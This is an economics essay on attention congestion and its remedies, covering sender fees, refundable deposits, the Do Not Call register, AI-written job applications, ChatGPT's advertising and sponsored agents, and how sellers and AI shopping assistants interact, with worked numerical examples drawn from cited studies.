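The model also lets each firm send only one message. Jinushi (2023), in *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion*, allows repeated messages and finds that charging for them can make congestion worse. The charge may drive out firms with little to gain, and the remaining firms then find it worthwhile to send several copies each. In some cases, once firms have started competing this way, keeping the charge at any fixed level won't lead to an efficient outcome. Jinushi's remedy is to raise the charge until everyone stops sending and then lower it gradually,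 which would be hard to do with a real postal service.

The case for charging senders is strongest when many firms sell the same product. American households received more than six billion credit card offers in 2005 and responded to about 0.3% of them. If the cards are all alike, a new sender mostly takes customers from the others, as in the contest over a fixed market. A charge then turns some of the money that firms waste on sending offers into public revenue.

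### Knowing whom to write to

The firms in the example all want the same reader. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) studies senders who value some receivers more than others. If sending is cheap, taxing messages can benefit every sender, either because the government returns the money to senders in equal lump sums or because senders know enough about the receivers.

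For example, suppose a shoe shop and a garden shop can write to a runner and a gardener, who each read only one letter. A shop earns $10 if the person interested in its goods reads its letter, and $2 if the other person does. At 50 cents a letter, both shops write to both people. Each letter has an even chance of being read, so each shop earns $6 on average and keeps $5 after postage. At $1.20 a letter, writing to the wrong person costs more than it earns on average. Each shop then writes only to the person interested in its goods, who is now certain to read the letter, and keeps $8.80.

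If the shops couldn't tell the runner from the gardener, they would keep writing to both and pay more postage. AI that predicts people's interests could therefore make a charge on messages more acceptable to senders.

An earlier version of *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* found that making messages more expensive to send benefits most receivers but not all. Anderson and de Palma explain that some people already get fewer messages than they would like. If a third person were worth only $1 to the shoe shop and nothing to the garden shop, that person would get a letter if sending one cost 50 cents but not if it cost $1.20.

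### Bans, registers and prices

A telephone call disturbs people even if they don't answer. Suppose the 100 firms call instead of writing, with all the other figures unchanged. The person gets $14.40 of value from the 24 calls they answer, at 60 cents each, but hears the phone ring 80 times. If they would pay more than 18 cents to avoid each ring, they would rather have no calls.

An opt-out register lets such people leave while everyone else stays. Anderson and de Palma find that a register is better than a ban, because a ban also stops calls that both sides want. But too many people opt out, since they ignore what callers lose. In this example, people leave once each ring costs them 18 cents, though calls raise total welfare as long as that cost is below $1.38.

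The table compares the remedies for someone who loses 50 cents per ring.

| Remedy | Calls | Person called | Callers | Government or platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 80 | −$25.60 | $96.00 | $0 | $70.40 |
| Ban, or opting out | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Government charge of $2.40 | 50 | −$2.50 | $75.00 | $120.00 | $192.50 |
| Price set and kept by the person | 33 | $213.30 | $55.60 | $0 | $268.90 |
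| Price set and kept by one platform | 33 | $11.10 | $55.60 | $202.20 | $268.90 |

Letting people set their own price, as Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff proposed in 2003, allows deals that an opt-out register rules out. A single platform that sells access, such as a telephone company or a chatbot provider, has its own reason to remove congestion, because callers pay more for a call that someone is sure to answer. Here both methods add $6.07 to the 60 cents, and they differ only in who gets the money.

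They diverge when calls are more annoying. A person who loses $5 per ring would raise the price until only 24 firms called, for a total welfare gain of $104. The platform ignores the annoyance and still sells 33 calls, which raises the total gain to $119. At $9 per ring, the person would accept nine calls, for a total gain of $15, while the platform's 33 calls would cause a total loss of $14. This assumes that annoyed customers can't leave the platform.

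### A deposit that the reader can return

Any upfront charge also falls on senders the reader would be happy to hear from. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) propose a refundable bond instead. To send a message, a stranger must put down a deposit, and the reader sets the amount. After reading the message, the reader either keeps the deposit or returns it.

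If the reader always keeps the bond, it works like a personal price. Loder and colleagues show that even this can do better than a perfect spam filter, which blocks every message the reader doesn't want. Suppose messages cost nothing to send and are worth anything from 0 to 100 cents to the sender. Reading one takes effort worth 10 cents and brings the reader a benefit of 0 to 10 cents, so the reader loses 5 cents on average. The filter would block everything, including messages worth a dollar to the sender, while a bond would let the sender pay the reader to look at them.

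But the reader will probably ask for too large a deposit. By Loder and colleagues' formulas, the best deposit for total welfare is 5 cents, which is the reader's average loss, while the best deposit for the reader is 52.5 cents. At 52.5 cents, the reader gains at the senders' expense, and total welfare is about $34 for every 100 messages that people might send, compared with $45 under open access.

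Returning deposits to welcome senders reduces this problem. An old friend gets the money back, so sending costs more for telemarketers and others who expect to be unwelcome. Once the reader knows a sender, later messages need no deposit, whereas a tax would apply to every message. The system needs reliable identities, or a spammer could pose as a friend. People might also pretend to be interested in a product to collect deposits from its sellers.

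In Anderson and de Palma's model, charging senders leads readers to give messages more attention, partly because readers expect messages that cost more to send to be better. *Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reports two laboratory experiments on email postage. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was important. In practice, readers may give messages more attention only after they notice that the messages have improved.

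### What the Do Not Call register did

The United States set up an opt-out register for telemarketing in 2003. By September 2025 it held 259 million telephone numbers, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Telemarketers must remove registered numbers from their lists at least every 31 days. A few years after the register opened, Anderson and de Palma described a dramatic fall in telemarketing.

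Companies can call existing customers whose numbers are on the National Do Not Call list, and charities, survey firms and political campaigns can call listed numbers too. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026) notes that qualifying charities and political callers can get the full list free, while most telemarketers pay for anything beyond five area codes.

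The register fails mainly against callers who ignore the law. People made 5.0 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025. In 2025, 1.6 million complaints were about robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, and 0.8 million were about live callers. Debt reduction schemes and impostors were among the most common subjects. An FTC press release describes the fall in complaints since 2021 as a fall in unwanted calls, but the agency doesn't verify complaints, and their number would also drop if people gave up reporting.

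In the congestion model, a register that only honest firms obey could make the remaining calls worse. If lawful sellers stop calling, fraudsters make a larger share of the calls from unknown numbers, and people have less reason to answer any of them. This also hurts honest callers that are exempt from the register, such as charities.

Enforcement against the companies that carry illegal calls may work better than relying on fraudsters to check a do-not-call list. The Independent quotes the FTC as saying that robocall complaints remain well below their 2017 peak, partly because the agency pursued internet telephone providers that helped illegal callers. Holding these providers responsible gives them a reason to refuse such customers.

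US law prohibits unsolicited calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", according to the federal communications regulator's annual report on robocalls (FCC, 2025). The FCC ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. A company therefore needs a person's written permission before it can use an AI voice to make them a sales call, whether or not they are on the register. But a human who reads out an AI-written pitch counts as a live caller, so people have to opt out of those calls. The FTC's figures don't separate AI voices from ordinary recordings, so they can't show whether AI contributed to the rise in complaints in 2025.

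### Job applications after ChatGPT

Careful letters used to take time to write, so people sent fewer of them, and readers could infer something about the writer from the effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, study how Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, changed when AI let applicants write such letters with almost no effort. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. They compare the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the site also added its own AI tool for writing applications.

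The average job received 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release and 62.7 afterwards. The number of jobs posted per month hardly changed, but more people applied, and each sent more applications on average. AI may not explain all of this growth. The site's own tool wrote 14% of the applications in the later period, and Galdin and Silbert could not see who used ChatGPT or similar tools elsewhere.

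Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each letter fitted its job, using nine questions such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. Questions about tailoring counted double, and letters that were nearly copies of the applicant's other letters got no credit for tailoring. On a scale from 0 to 18, the average was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 near the end of the period. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9.

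Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in their asking price. Employers had good reason to value such letters, because applicants who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took less time scored higher.

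Attention congestion explains only part of this change. The share of applications that employers considered fell by about 14 percentage points, but the number they considered per job rose from 12 to about 17. They also learned less from each letter than before.

Galdin and Silbert could not observe workers' ability, so they estimated it with a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with letters that took no effort to write and gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers who were also expensive. Without informative letters, employers had little evidence that these workers were worth their higher prices, because other information on the site, such as ratings, did not predict ability well.

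| Simulated effect of letters losing all value | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Less than +1% |
| Total welfare | −1% |

Employers lose little because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. Workers lose some income but no longer spend time on letters, so total welfare falls only slightly. The simulation goes further than what had happened by 2024, when employers still gave some weight to good letters. It also leaves out any help AI gives people in doing the jobs.

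A flat application fee would probably reduce the number of applications, but it might not restore the information employers used to get from the letters. In Galdin and Silbert's model, able workers found it easier to write a good letter, so the effort separated them from the others. A $2 fee is the same for everyone, so it would discourage weak applicants more than strong ones only if the weak applicants knew their chances were worse. A refundable deposit might do better, since applicants who expected an employer to find them unsuitable would expect to lose it.

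Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that cover letters became less informative, but they found no evidence of an effect on overall hiring rates or wages. Who gets hired could still have changed a lot, because both can stay similar when different people are hired. The wage result does, however, cast some doubt on the 5% fall in wages in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Cui and colleagues warn that AI could overwhelm employers in markets with fewer limits on applying, and that the loss of information could do more harm where employers have no other credible way to judge applicants.

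## Sponsored agents inside ChatGPT

Congestion is easier to prevent when one platform, called a gatekeeper, decides which persuaders reach the user and at what price. OpenAI is the gatekeeper for ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in September it began testing ones that open a conversation with a business's own AI agent.

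### From labelled advertisements to agents

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's advertising rules in January. OpenAI said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and always to offer a way to avoid advertisements.

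OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. The company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have responded to. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the chats. During the test, OpenAI kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

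OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by 31 August advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. By October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents on 16 September. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a labelled conversation with the business's agent and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this conversation is separate from the user's original chat and distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers". OpenAI is testing the format with selected advertisers in the United States. According to Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT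 ad format where the click opens a conversation*, OpenAI first builds a profile of the business from its website. The business can then add instructions, product lists, connections to live data and forms that collect customers' details.

An agent could help the user who wants running shoes by learning that the last pair slipped on wet pavement and recommending one with better grip. But it might also learn that the user would happily pay $120. If OpenAI let businesses set discounts for each person, the agent would then have no reason to offer this user a discount.

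The user also hears from only one company in that conversation. The best protection is probably to go back to the original chat and ask ChatGPT whether the agent's claims are true and what rival shoes cost. This gives the user a second source of advice that the shoe company hasn't paid for, but it works only if the user bothers to ask and ChatGPT's answers are independent.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI selects advertisements outside the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other. This separation is some evidence that the replies are independent of advertising. But OpenAI could still favour advertisers through the model's training or instructions. Outsiders could check by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, and comparing how often it recommends that company.

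It would be harder to check how OpenAI matches advertisements to users. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reported on 26 November that the matching relies on search queries written by OpenAI's own system. Advertisers can't see these queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to an advertisement. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that only OpenAI knows why a particular persuader reached a particular person.

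### How many advertisements to let in

OpenAI sells advertising space through a second-price auction weighted by relevance, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. In a common version of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose one shoe company bids $3 a click and 2% of users would click its ad, while another bids $2 and 4% would click. The first bid is worth 6 cents per view and the second 8 cents, so the second company wins. It pays $1.50 a click, the lowest price that matches its rival's 6 cents per view.

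This favours advertisements that people want to click on, which helps users if they click on what suits them. It doesn't favour the company with the lowest price or the most accurate claims.

The platform must also decide how many advertisements to show. Suppose a user spends an hour a day with an AI assistant. Each advertisement is worth 12 cents to the advertiser, minus one cent for every advertisement the user sees in that hour, because users give each one less attention when there are more. If the platform can charge the full value, showing six advertisements earns it 6 × 6 = 36 cents. A seventh would sell for 5 cents but lower the price of the other six by one cent each, so revenue would fall to 35 cents. If each advertisement also drove away 5% of users, the platform would earn the most by showing five.

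Users who dislike advertisements may buy a subscription instead of leaving, which gives the platform less reason to limit advertising. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* forecasts that 6% will switch to a paid plan. If enough free users subscribe to avoid advertisements, a platform could profit from showing more than they will tolerate.

OpenAI's revenue goals also push it to admit more advertisers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports targets of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if advertising had earned the August rate since February, OpenAI would have needed about $485 million a month from September to reach the 2026 target, nearly six times that rate. The August rate is about $1 a year per weekly user. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion users for October,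 and with that many users the 2030 target would require about $83 from each.

Counts of how often advertisements appear vary widely.

| Who counted | Questions asked | How often an advertisement appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adthena, early in the test | More than 500 | 0.8% of responses |
| WIRED, by March 2026 | 500 | About 20% of questions in new conversations |
| Evertune, May to June 2026 | More than 401,000 | 1 in 8 responses |

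The first count comes from ContentGrip's *Best Buy, Expedia and Enterprise test OpenAI's early ad model*, the second from LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026) and the third from Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. These counts don't establish a trend because the questions differed. WIRED found the most ads on travel questions, and Evertune, which sells marketing services to brands, asked about 12 commercial categories. People who mainly use ChatGPT for homework may see far fewer ads.

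*ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI began testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. An advertisement shown while someone waits for an image takes little attention from anything else, but it gives the platform less reason to shorten the wait. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has also turned to two advertising technology companies to fill space it hadn't sold. So for now, a shortage of suitable advertisers may be limiting the number of advertisements as much as concern for users is.

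### Several platforms with the same users

A gatekeeper that shares its users with other platforms has less reason to limit advertising. In *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, Anderson and Peitz (2023) study media markets in which users and advertisers each use several platforms. Every ad uses up some of the attention that ads on all the platforms depend on. Each platform bears only part of that loss, and less popular platforms bear a smaller part, so they carry more advertising.

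The earlier example shows why. Suppose a second assistant takes some of the user's hour, and advertisements on both compete for the same attention. If the other platform shows b advertisements, a platform that shows a of them earns

a × (12 − a − b)

which is highest when a = (12 − b)/2. In equilibrium each platform shows four, so the user sees eight in the hour instead of six. The table assumes that the user loses 2 cents' worth of attention to each advertisement.

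| | One platform | Two platforms, 30 minutes each | Two platforms, 36 and 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements seen | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Rate per hour on the larger platform | 6 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Rate per hour on the smaller platform | – | 8 | 10 |
| Price per advertisement | 6 cents | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Platforms' combined revenue | 36 cents | 32 cents | 32 cents |
| User's loss of attention | 12 cents | 16 cents | 16 cents |

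The user gains from the second assistant only if having two to choose from is worth more than 4 cents a day. Anderson and Peitz likewise find that a new platform's entry lowers the quality of the experience on every platform, and that in some settings this outweighs the benefit of more variety. The example exaggerates the problem because it assumes users spend a fixed amount of time on each platform. If users moved to the less cluttered one, both platforms would have more reason to limit clutter.

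Evertune notes that Google is also introducing advertisements in its AI search products. When an existing assistant starts to carry advertisements, users put up with more clutter without getting a new service, though the revenue may improve the one they already use.

An entrant without advertisements would be better for users. In the example, the first platform would go back to showing six advertisements, and the user would have a second assistant without seeing more advertisements than before. But those six would be packed into less time, which might drive more users to the entrant.

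### Paying to change the words

ChatGPT's advertisers buy a space next to the answer. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction in which advertisers pay to influence the text itself. Each advertiser supplies a language model that gives a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, language models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) The auction averages these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids. With two advertisers whose bids are b₁ and b₂,

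probability of a word = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂)/(b₁ + b₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from their models. The auction then picks a word at random according to the result and repeats the process for the next one.

Dütting and colleagues use the example of a Hawaiian resort and an airline that share an advertisement. Suppose the text so far is "Book your". The resort's model gives "stay" a probability of 80% and "flight" 20%, while the airline's gives "stay" 10% and "flight" 90%. The resort bids 3 cents a word and the airline bids 1 cent. The probability of "stay" is then

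(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1)/4 = 62.5%

compared with 10% if the resort had bid nothing.

The resort pays only when its bid changes the word. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and the word is "stay" if the number is below 0.625. If the draw is 0.05, "stay" would have appeared without the bid, so the resort pays nothing. If it is 0.45, the resort needed to bid at least 1 cent to get "stay", so it pays 1 cent instead of the 3 cents it bid. If it is 0.70, the word is "flight" and the resort pays nothing. On average, it pays about 0.45 cents for this word.

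An advantage of simple averaging is that a higher bid always brings the probabilities closer to what the bidder wants. Dütting and colleagues show that averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't guarantee this. With that method, if two advertisers both want a word to appear half the time, equal bids can make it appear five times in nine. In their demonstrations, the text shifted smoothly from promoting one advertiser to promoting the other as the bids changed, with a joint advertisement in between.

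The auction was designed for space set aside for commercial content, where a label could still cover the whole text. Applying it to ChatGPT's answers would put users at risk. Suppose ChatGPT would normally recommend a certain shoe in one answer in ten, while the shoe company's model would recommend it in nine. If the company bid 1 cent and the platform gave its own model a weight of 3, three answers in ten would recommend the shoe, two of them because the company had paid. The user couldn't tell which two. With a separate, labeled slot, the answer would still recommend the shoe one time in ten, and the user would know which words the company bought.

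Dütting and colleagues cite a design by Mordo and colleagues that merges an ordinary answer with an advertisement, and one by Dubey and colleagues in which companies bid for a place in an AI-written summary. OpenAI's rules do not allow this kind of merging.

### What users notice and trust

*LLMAdBench* (2026) has people compare two versions of a chatbot's response, both containing ads. They say which version reads more smoothly, which has the more noticeable ad, which keeps the rest of the response more useful, and which ad they would be more likely to click. They also say which version seems more trustworthy and less manipulative, and which they prefer overall.

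Asking about visibility separately is sensible, since an advertisement can read smoothly because it is hard to spot. A developer that trained a model only on users' overall preferences might teach it to hide advertising, much as the models in *Moloch's Bargain* learned to exaggerate from an audience's votes. But people making the comparison are told that both versions contain an advertisement, while someone using a chatbot at home sees one response and may not suspect anything. To measure how often people miss woven-in advertising, researchers would have to show them a single response and ask only afterwards whether it contained any.

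In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with a political chatbot, revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. An advertisement may likewise influence readers more if they mistake it for neutral advice.

OpenAI's figures concern labelled advertisements. In March the company reported that these had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of them. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence that users welcome the advertisements, because they may ignore them or find that closing them isn't worth the effort.

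Free users' choice between seeing advertisements and getting fewer messages would be a better test. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the extra messages compensate users for accepting advertisements. The share of free users who opt out of advertisements, and how that share changes with the number of messages they lose, would show how much the advertisements bother them.

Some evidence suggests that free users accept the bargain. In the first two experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users leaned towards a version of ChatGPT with advertising, while paying subscribers consistently preferred a subscription. These preferences between business models don't show whether the advertising leads people to better purchases.

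Evidence from advertisers is mixed. OpenAI says one online retailer earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertising over 28 days. If that means $3 of sales for each $1 spent, a shop that keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales before advertising costs would get back only 75 cents per advertising dollar, and would lose money unless those customers came back. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies complained of poor results on LinkedIn a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion rate.

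OpenAI also quotes a technology partner as saying that over 80% of visits from ChatGPT advertisements came from new customers. A customer who is new to one company may have left another. If so, the advertising is combative, but the money advertisers spend goes to OpenAI and can help pay for the free service instead of being wasted.

Sponsored agents may sell more than basic advertisements do. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* reports a claim by Smartly, an advertising technology firm, that a similar format on Meta's platforms brings five times as many sales as basic advertisements. Smartly sells that format, and the figure can't show whether the chats helped buyers choose well or just made them more likely to buy.

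### Free access and promises to stay free of advertising

OpenAI argues that advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use better AI, with higher usage limits. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made this case in February, replying to Super Bowl advertisements by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to AIChief, Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused it of making an expensive product for "rich people". Someone who would never pay $20 a month for ChatGPT may gain far more from free access than they lose by scrolling past a few advertisements.

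The advertising also falls mainly on people who don't pay. Researchers created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. If advertising began to distort ChatGPT's advice, poorer users would probably bear more of the harm. This doesn't refute the case for free access, since the same people may benefit most from it.

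The worry about distortion is older than chatbots. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* quotes an early paper on Google in which its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers. Google later became one of the world's largest sellers of advertising, so a founder's sincere objection to advertising may not last once the revenue is available.

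Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* says the promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users haven't asked for. Forrester doubts that the promise will last, because Altman changed his position on advertising and Anthropic could also attract users with an ad-free product and then reverse course.

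Either company can change its policy, so users have to judge whether it would benefit from doing so. Breaking a promise is less likely to benefit a company if many users would notice and leave. Users would immediately notice an advertisement beside Claude's answers, so Anthropic would find it hard to quietly break its promise not to show any. A slight bias in ChatGPT's answers towards advertisers would be much harder to see, so checking OpenAI's promise of independent answers depends more on outside testing.

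## Shopping assistants that work for the buyer

If an AI provider keeps its promise to take no money from sellers, its assistant can check every shop's prices for the user, much as price advertising helped people compare eyeglass prices. It can also read small print that the user would skip. But sellers can respond by changing their prices and by writing their pitches for the assistant instead of the user.

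### When a good shortlist leads to a worse purchase

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, where A has the highest quality and C the lowest. Without AI, buyers see only A and C, the two products that a shopping platform hosts. With AI, they can also get B from an outside seller. The AI knows what every product is worth to every buyer. It is either an assistant, which shortlists the two best products and lets the buyer choose, or an agent, which selects the best one and asks only for approval.

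People who compare two products on their own overweight whichever attribute stands out. If the prices differ by a larger ratio than the qualities do, buyers focus too much on price and count only part of what each product is worth to them.

This example uses Guo and colleagues' formulas. Buyers' values for A are spread evenly between $0 and $200. To each buyer, B is worth 55% as much as A, and C half as much as A. Production is free, and buyers who focus on price count only 70% of a product's worth.

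For example, A might be worth $95 to a buyer. Without AI, A costs $40 and C costs $10. A costs four times as much as C but has only twice the quality, so price stands out. To this buyer, A seems to offer a gain of $26.50 (70% of $95, minus $40) and C a gain of $23.25. The buyer chooses A, for a true gain of $55.

With the assistant, competition from B lowers A's price to $32.52, while B costs $2.04. The assistant correctly shortlists both. But the buyer's apparent gain is now $34.53 from B and only $33.98 from A, so the buyer switches to B. The true gain from B is $50.21, which is less than the buyer gained before and less than the $62.48 that A would now have given.

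This happens to the 5.5% of buyers who value A at between about $86 and $97. At these prices, the assistant could have prevented this buyer's mistake by showing A next to C, the worst of the three. C would have seemed to offer $32.32, and the buyer would have kept A. An accurate ranking therefore doesn't always produce the best shortlist.

An agent that selects directly avoids the mistake, but sellers then set different prices.

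| | No AI | Assistant shortlists | Agent selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $40.00 | $32.52 | $46.46 |
| Price of B | – | $2.04 | $2.92 |
| Price of C | $10.00 | $0.93 | $1.33 |
| Gain of the buyer who values A at $95 | $55.00 | $50.21 | $49.33 |
| Average gain of all buyers | $64.10 | $71.70 | $64.20 |
| Sellers' and platform's revenue per buyer | $25.70 | $17.60 | $25.10 |
| Total welfare per buyer | $89.80 | $89.30 | $89.30 |

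Without AI, A's seller has to keep the price down because buyers undervalue A's quality. The agent gives that quality its full weight, so the seller can charge more. At the new prices, B is the best choice for the buyer in the example, but that buyer was better off with A at $40. Total welfare falls slightly with either kind of AI, because some buyers move from A to a worse product that is no cheaper to make.

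The platform takes a share of the sales of the products it hosts. Once buyers can find all three products anyway, it earns the most by hosting A and B. It then collects commission on about $25 of sales per buyer with the agent, compared with $17 with the assistant, but the average buyer gains $7.50 more with the assistant. Guo and colleagues find that the platform earns at least as much with the agent as with the assistant in every case where they can compare the two.

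Prices can also rise with the assistant if the platform already hosted A and B. B's seller charges everyone the same price, but the assistant shows B next to A to some buyers and next to C to others. If winning the second group would take a large price cut, B's seller may stop competing for that group and charge the first group more, which lets A's seller raise its price too.

### How rental companies respond

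Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market to see how much of an assistant's savings would remain once sellers responded. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Each company also had a pricing tool that recommended rates and fees.

The companies charged about $70 a day, although each rental cost them $80, and made up the difference with fees. Renters who didn't refill the tank paid up to $15. The booking form also pre-selected an add-on costing up to $12, which renters could cancel online before a deadline buried in the contract. Renters who failed to get a car spent $120 on taxis.

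After eight periods without assistants, half the renters got one. In the main version, the assistant could cancel the add-on itself once the renter had approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never got an assistant, which let the researchers measure the effect on bystanders. They also ran copies of each market in which no renter had an assistant, and copies in which the companies couldn't respond.

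The assistants helped mostly by getting tasks finished. Renters without one opened the small print on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. The on-time cancellation rate was 97% with an assistant that could act and 93% with one that could only advise. About one in six days without an assistant ended without a car, usually because the renter never finished booking, and this never happened with an assistant.

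Economists had warned that other customers might end up paying for such savings. If a fee brings in $10 per customer and half the customers use an assistant to avoid it, companies must raise the daily rate by $5 to break even. Customers with an assistant then save $5 overall, while the others pay $5 more. Huang and Xiao used their measurements of behaviour to make their own forecast, in which companies and renters follow simple rules. The table compares this forecast with the average of 30 simulated markets. Figures are in dollars per renter per day, except for the share of fee revenue.

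| | Forecast | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with an assistant, first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
| Saving with an assistant, after companies adapt | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Share of lost fee revenue that companies recover | 66% | 55% |
| Extra spending by renters without an assistant | $3.60 | $0.40 |

Renters with an assistant kept about two-thirds of their savings. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills, which is largely a transfer from the companies. The other $3.70 came from getting a car instead of taking taxis. If taxi fares reflect what the rides cost to provide, much of that is a real gain, because a rental that costs $80 to supply replaces a day of taxi rides that costs $120.

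The effect on renters without an assistant was too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval from a $0.60 saving to a $1.30 loss). The companies raised their daily rates but also cut their fees, and everyone benefited from the cuts. In about a fifth of cases, a company dropped its fees altogether.

This result depended on how the companies behaved. When companies played by language models faced simpler simulated renters who didn't read contracts, they defended their fees and bystanders paid $5.60 more. When a different family of models played every part, bystanders saved $4.70. When only the companies used the second family's model, most of them still dropped their fees.

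A company can also keep its fees by making it harder to cancel. When customers could cancel only by phone, the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time fell to 13%. A right to cancel online might therefore protect users more than a better assistant would.

The simulated renters read far more than people do, and they failed a realism check that Huang and Xiao had set in advance. Huang and Xiao cite field research in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. They also cite a randomised experiment by Benjamin Lu and colleagues in a real online marketplace, where a tool that showed shoppers the full price, including fees, removed most of the overcharging. The experiment couldn't show how sellers would respond if many people used such a tool.

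### Selling to the assistant

A seller that can't reach the user can try to influence the assistant. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to test what affects an assistant's choices. Three AI models each chose from eight products in two rows of four, with no instructions about what the user wanted. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and labels. The table shows their estimates. The position figures are calculated from those estimates for eight identical products, each of which an unbiased shopper would choose 12.5% of the time.

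| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in the best position | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
| Chosen in the worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Product chosen 10% of the time, with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Same product with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Same product with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

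The models gave less weight to labelled advertising, which gives the user some protection. But the shop's own endorsement influenced them so strongly that a seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge 65% to 138% more without losing sales. A shop could undo that protection by selling the label to the highest bidder.

Telling the models to ignore a product's position made little difference, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of product data. The bias could also change between versions. An early release of Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to choose products in the bottom row, while the official release was more likely to choose those in the top row.

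Allouah and colleagues then had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the AI shopper without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

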